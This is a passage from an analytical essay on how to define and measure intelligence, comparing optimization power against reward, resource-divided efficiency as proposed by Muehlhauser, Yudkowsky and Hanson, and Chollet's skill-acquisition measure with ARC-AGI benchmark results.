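| Agent Y | 1 bit, reward 0.99 | 1 bit, reward 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |

X scores 10 bits in the first environment because only one outcome in 1,024 is that good. Y scores 1 bit each time because half the outcomes are at least as good as the one it gets. X is five times as powerful as Y when measured in bits, but Y gets almost twice as much reward. X barely beats an agent that picks outcomes at random, which would get an average reward of 0.495.

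The two measures disagree because bits depend only on the order of the outcomes. If the 511 good outcomes were worth 0.01 instead of 0.99, both agents' bits would stay the same, but Y's average reward would fall to 0.01 and X would score higher than Y on both measures. Bits suit an observer who knows which outcomes an agent prefers but not by how much. Rewards require and use that extra information.

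Muehlhauser's examples suggest that he wanted a measure closer to reward. Watson, much like X, is superb in one environment and useless in another, and Muehlhauser does not mean to count it as a powerful cross-domain optimizer. But neither average guarantees breadth. If the good outcomes are worth 0.01, X wins on both while failing completely in half its environments.

### Which domains count

If every possible problem counted equally, no agent could beat chance. Suppose an agent sees three coin tosses and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four tosses, and each opening of three can continue with heads or tails, so any rule for predicting the fourth toss is right in exactly eight of the 16. A rule based on patterns in the first three tosses does no better than one that always predicts heads. Results of this kind are known as "no free lunch" theorems. One agent can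 be better than another in general only if some problems count for more than others.

Legg and Hutter's weights strongly favor simple problems. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, about a dozen typed characters, almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind these weights.

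It isn't clear that people would do well on formal measures of success across many environments. Muehlhauser says that the ability to achieve goals in many environments let humans dominate other species and adapt to almost every environment on land. Legg and Hutter are less sure how humans would score on their formula, because much of the human brain is specialized for information from human senses. They wonder whether some learning algorithms might be close behind people. Legg and Veness mention another group's experiment in which people did no better than a basic learning program at finding rewards in small artificial worlds. They suspect that the patterns in those worlds suited algorithms better than humans.

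So somebody has to choose what counts as "a wide range of environments." Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. That is probably close to what Muehlhauser had in mind, since his book is about whether machines will surpass people at things that matter to people. But this restriction makes the definition depend on human concerns, which Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid, and it doesn't settle how much weight each task gets. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the phrase "human-level intelligence" because there is no standard distribution of tasks and no agreed way to combine different abilities into one level.

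### Breadth in late 2026

Muehlhauser's 2011 contrast between humans and programs that did one thing well is out of date. Genewein and colleagues list recent work by AI systems, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch, a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI systems have also looked for new medical uses for existing drugs, found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and drafted repairs for those flaws. Watson's successors still could not swim out of a lake, but they could give useful advice on how to get out.

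Their abilities are uneven, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, called them "jagged" because the same systems excelled on difficult tests and failed at some basic tasks. One way to describe such a system is with a profile that scores each ability separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and gives each one 10% of the total. It leaves out physical skills in order to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors", so Watson's inability to swim would not lower its score.

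On this scale GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5's profile included full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average can hide the complete absence of one ability behind exceptional strength in another, as happened with agent X. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would have scored zero. Legg has also moved towards profiles. He co-authored *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose framework tests ten cognitive faculties on tasks that developers have not seen and reports a system's strengths and weaknesses as a "cognitive profile".

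Tasks also differ in how easy their results are to check. A computer can check a formal proof, and tests can show whether translated software still works. It is much harder to check whether a research question was worth asking.

Legg and Hutter's definition is based on reward, and every environment in their framework gives the agent a reward that shows how well it is doing. Legg and Veness say that practically any problem fits this framework, from a game of chess to writing an award-winning novel. That is true if somebody can supply the reward. The rules of chess do this, but a novelist may work for years before any prize committee reads the book, and has to judge in the meantime whether it is any good. A machine could do well in a very wide range of environments that supply a reward and still be poor at work where much of the difficulty lies in deciding what would count as success.

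## Efficient: dividing by the resources used

Ten billion dollars from Bill Gates would let Muehlhauser achieve far more of his goals without, he thinks, making him more intelligent. In his chapter, he therefore divides the ability by what the agent spends:

intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used

Legg and Hutter's definition does not divide by the resources used, although one of the 71 definitions they collected, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, mentions the use of limited resources, including time.

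Without the division, a definition based on achieving goals can turn into a definition of power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains. Someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concedes the point and adds that, by this definition, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Muehlhauser could reply that a head of state uses an army, a treasury and the obedience of millions, which all belong in the denominator. But nobody has a unit for obedience, so he could not say how much these resources should lower Stalin's score.

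Muehlhauser used a different argument in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), which he wrote with Anna Salamon. If two agents can shape the world equally well, but one needs much more computing time and other resources, the one that needs less seems to be optimizing more intelligently. This is persuasive, but it doesn't require dividing by resources, because the agents achieve the same amount and differ only in what they use. Division is needed when one agent both achieves more and uses more, a case the argument does not cover. In the paper's third footnote, Muehlhauser and Salamon call the definition a starting point and suggest that later work could measure optimization power over a standard set of environments, with a penalty for using resources.

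Muehlhauser's 2013 MIRI blog post *What is Intelligence?* repeats the two-agent argument but leaves out Gates. It is also more cautious, saying that "perhaps" we could use "intelligence" to mean optimization power divided by resources. In a footnote, Muehlhauser admits that this is still vague and proposes giving more weight to the goals and environments we care about, such as doing science in our own solar system.

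Muehlhauser defends the vagueness by pointing out that engineers made steady progress on self-driving cars without agreeing on what counted as one. He adds in a note that they had precise measures, such as accident rates and how often a car got stuck. But the engineers did not need to combine these measures into a single score for how self-driving a car was.

Dividing by resources goes back to Yudkowsky. A senior AI researcher had suggested measuring an AI system by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded Yudkowsky of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that people count lines of code as produced when they should count them as spent. In Yudkowsky's view, if two systems do the same task, the one that needs more memory is less intelligent. A later commenter thought he had missed the researcher's point, since giving AI systems more computing power has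 made them more capable. Both can be right, because computing power may predict what a system can do and still be one of the resources its performance should be divided by.

### What counts as a resource

Yudkowsky counts limbs among a person's resources, along with time, memory, processing power and senses. This lets him say that a man who loses his limbs becomes less powerful but no less intelligent. But the man's score would stay the same only if his power and his resources shrank by the same proportion, and nobody knows what proportion of a person's resources limbs make up.

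Dividing by resources doesn't help with a chess computer that cannot move its pieces, because a machine that changes nothing has no optimization power to divide. One reader asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if nobody were there to carry out its moves. Someone replied by asking how anyone could then tell it from a heavy metal box, and another reader claimed to have a tree near home that played excellent chess but had no way to communicate. A sensible test is to imagine connecting a screen to each, since Deep Blue would then play chess and the tree would not. This treats intelligence as an ability that an agent may have no chance to use, which fits Muehlhauser's wording better than it fits Yudkowsky's measure of results.

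Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper lists extra computing resources among the advantages that could make machines vastly more intelligent than humans, but readers pointed out that extra hardware also increases the denominator in the paper's own definition of intelligence. One of them proposed distinguishing external resources, which give an agent more actions to choose from, from internal resources, which help it choose. Intelligence would then be optimization power with the available actions held fixed. Under this rule, a larger brain could make someone more intelligent, but a gift from Gates or enough money to bribe the person setting the test would not. The distinction is not always clear. Another reader replied that losing his hands would make him worse at problems that have nothing to do with hands, because he could no longer take notes.

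Knowledge can also be a resource. Suppose a fool learns the password to an abandoned bank account holding a fortune. He can now do things that Einstein can't, but nobody would call him more intelligent. The money he later spends can go in the denominator, as with Gates, but logging in takes almost no time or effort. If the password is eight random characters from a set of 64, typing it correctly counts as 48 bits of optimization. Einstein would need about 140 trillion guesses on average. If we divide by time or effort, the fool scores as highly intelligent. To avoid this, we would have to count what he already knew as a resource. Yudkowsky suggested an alternative measure that comes closer to doing so, based on how much earlier mental work it takes to get the same result with equal or fewer resources.

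An agent's efficiency also depends on when its resources are counted. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told Muehlhauser that he says "given initial resources" instead of "resources used". Acquiring resources helps with most goals, so how much an agent has later depends partly on its optimization power. Suppose Muehlhauser had persuaded Gates to give him the ten billion dollars. Spending the money would count against him under the original wording, but under Tallinn's the money would be part of what he achieved, because he began with only his powers of persuasion.

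Muehlhauser accepted this as fair but left the chapter unchanged because the qualification would have interrupted its flow. He said he could clarify the point whenever it came up. But the amendment matters because Stalin was a cobbler's son. If we count only the resources he started with, his score goes back up and Patel's objection applies again.

A reader of Yudkowsky's posts defined a resource as anything that can serve several goals but can't be used for the others once it is spent on one. By this definition, it makes no sense to ask how efficiently an agent pursues its ultimate goal, since it has nothing else to save its resources for. What counts as a resource also depends on who has it. The energy in an atomic nucleus is useless to an agent that can't extract it, just as a diamond is useless to somebody dying of thirst. Another reader worried that this makes Muehlhauser's definition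 circular, because we need to know what an intelligent agent could use before we can say what its resources are.

### Hanson's production function

Robin Hanson objected to the division as soon as Yudkowsky proposed it. He recommended a production function, which economists use to describe how output varies with each of several inputs. A farm's harvest, for example, depends on land, water, labor and the farmer's skill, and an economist would ask how much the harvest would grow with one more hectare if everything else stayed the same. A better farmer gets more from the same land, water and labor. Hanson admitted that it would be hard to group very different tasks and inputs together, and to decide which input counts as "intelligence". Economists have studied how people's output varies with IQ, and he thought even that was difficult.

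Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) and conceded a good deal. He called dividing by resources "a very naive method" and gave a counterexample. Two minds might have the same goals and work in the same domain, with one achieving 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing operations and the other achieving 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky thought that one of them was probably much better designed, most likely the one that reached 80.

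He also asked Hanson why using the rate at which output grows with an input was any less naive, since that rate is itself the extra output divided by the extra input. The best answer is that a production function allows the rate to change as the budget grows. A farmer's tenth hectare may add much less output than the first, and a single ratio for the whole farm would not show this.

His stronger complaint was about prices. Economists can add up different inputs and outputs because markets put a price on each, but those prices depend on people's judgment, and a society with stupid hedge funds will value things badly. We also can't use an economy's own prices to measure how intelligent that economy is, because a more capable system might value the same things differently. Information is especially hard to price. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and a writer who draws on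 a thousand memories for an essay still has them all afterwards.

Yudkowsky considered one substitute for market prices, which he credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. An AI that manages its resources well will divide them among its tasks so that moving a little from one task to another gains nothing. Its expected utility then works as an internal currency. But an observer would first have to know that the AI manages its resources well. If a mind treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing power, memory may be twice as useful to it, or it may be bad at using its processor.

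Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources. He was willing to accept a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of minds and leaves others unranked. One mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. That is enough to call evolution stupid, because human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce far better designs than biology has. But the ordering doesn't rank the minds that scored 40 and 80 bits, because the more successful one also used more resources. Muehlhauser published the fraction three years later without these reservations.

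### The same method with a larger budget

Random search illustrates a problem with the ratio. If an agent tries N options at random and keeps the best, typically only about one in N of all possible options is at least as good, so the agent achieves about log₂ N bits of optimization.

| Number of tries | Bits earned | Bits per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | about 10 | 0.0098 |
| 1,048,576 | about 20 | 0.000019 |
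| 1,073,741,824 | about 30 | 0.000000028 |

The agent uses the same method each time, but its ratio is 512 times as high with 1,024 tries as with about a million. Whoever sets the number of tries can therefore choose the score. The ratio is highest for agents that make very few tries. One of Muehlhauser and Salamon's readers pointed out that bacteria might turn out to be smarter than humans, since they achieve much less but also use far fewer resources.

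Another reader imagined an AI whose optimization power doubles whenever its owner triples its resources. Each tripling cuts its ratio of power to resources by a third. After ten triplings, the AI is 1,024 times as powerful but, by this definition, less than 2% as intelligent. Anyone worried about what such a machine might do should look at its power rather than the ratio. Yudkowsky agreed that raw impact was a separate matter, and that we can discuss it directly in terms of optimization power.

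A simple way to correct for random search is to subtract the bits that blind guessing would achieve with the same number of operations. Suppose each guess takes one operation. A trillion guesses would achieve about 40 bits, so the first of Yudkowsky's two minds did no better than chance. Two trillion guesses would achieve about 41 bits, and the second mind beat that by 39, hitting a target about 550 billion times smaller than guessing would. Real guesses take many operations, so both minds probably did better than this, but the gap between them would be the same. This supports Yudkowsky's hunch about which mind was better designed. But the correction works only when both minds face the same task. A program that prints ten million zeros would still beat blind guessing by an enormous margin on a problem where zeros are the answer.

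People don't ordinarily use "intelligent" to mean this ratio either. A commenter compared an AI that runs on a supercomputer and thinks like a third-grader with one that runs on a phone, uses a thousandth of the resources and thinks like a second-grader. Most people would say the AI on the supercomputer was more intelligent, however inefficient it was. Muehlhauser can't dismiss this just because he has banned the word "intelligence", since the Gates example also relies on what people would say.

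The definition can't simply ignore the resources used, though. As a commenter on *Optimization* pointed out, the best algorithm would then usually be an exhaustive search, which tries every option and can't miss the best one. Another suggestion was to make a resource limit part of the task. If a chess player has three minutes to move, a program that needs a year will lose, so there is no need to divide by the resources used. This also suits Hanson's approach, since an examiner can repeat the test with different time limits and see how the results change.

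### Knowledge and experience as the scarce resources

The AI researcher François Chollet kept the idea of efficiency but changed the resources in the denominator. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking account of its prior knowledge, the experience it needed and how far it had to generalize. He argued that a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can get a system to any level of skill at a task. High skill is therefore weak evidence of how the system would cope with something new.

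For each task, Chollet's formula measures how far a system must go beyond what it has already encountered, and divides this by the system's prior knowledge plus its experience. It then averages the results over many tasks. The fool who knows the password gets no credit for typing it, because using something he already knew requires no generalization. The formula leaves out computation, although Chollet mentions that one could also consider time and energy. A machine that learns a game from three examples could therefore score well even if it needed a warehouse full of processors.

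Like Legg and Hutter's score, the formula can't be calculated exactly, so Chollet also designed a practical test, now called ARC-AGI. In its original form, each puzzle shows how a few colored grids change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the test, says it measures general intelligence through "skill acquisition efficiency". The foundation also publishes what each solution cost to run, so it tracks both Chollet's kind of resource and Yudkowsky's.

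Ordinary people can solve the puzzles without training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, and at least two solved it. In the foundation's 2025 contest, 1,455 teams submitted programs, and the best program solved 24% of a set of private tasks at a computing cost of $0.20 per task.

That program would score 120 percentage points per dollar on Muehlhauser's fraction. A person who solved every task and charged $5 for each would score 20, so the program would count as six times as intelligent as the person. If the price of computing then halved, the program would count as twelve times as intelligent without having changed. This is Yudkowsky's complaint about market prices, and it also applies to his own ratio if we measure resources in dollars.

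The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with unfamiliar games that an AI system has to learn by playing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task and connects the points for the same model at different reasoning levels. The curves typically flatten with more reasoning. If a model scored 40% for $1 and 50% for $10, for example, its ratio would fall from 40 points per dollar to 5. Such a curve is a simple production function with one input, and it gives more information than any single ratio. A buyer with $1 to spend per task could sensibly prefer a different model from a buyer with $10.

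ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's public demonstration games, dated 29 July 2026, at a cost of $2,986. The system, Tycho, is by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati. It holds one continuous conversation with an AI model throughout each game, and can have a working simulation of the game built and tested to help it plan. Because the games are public, developers can study them before building a system. The dollar figure does not measure how much Tycho's developers learned from the games, which is the resource that matters most under Chollet's definition.
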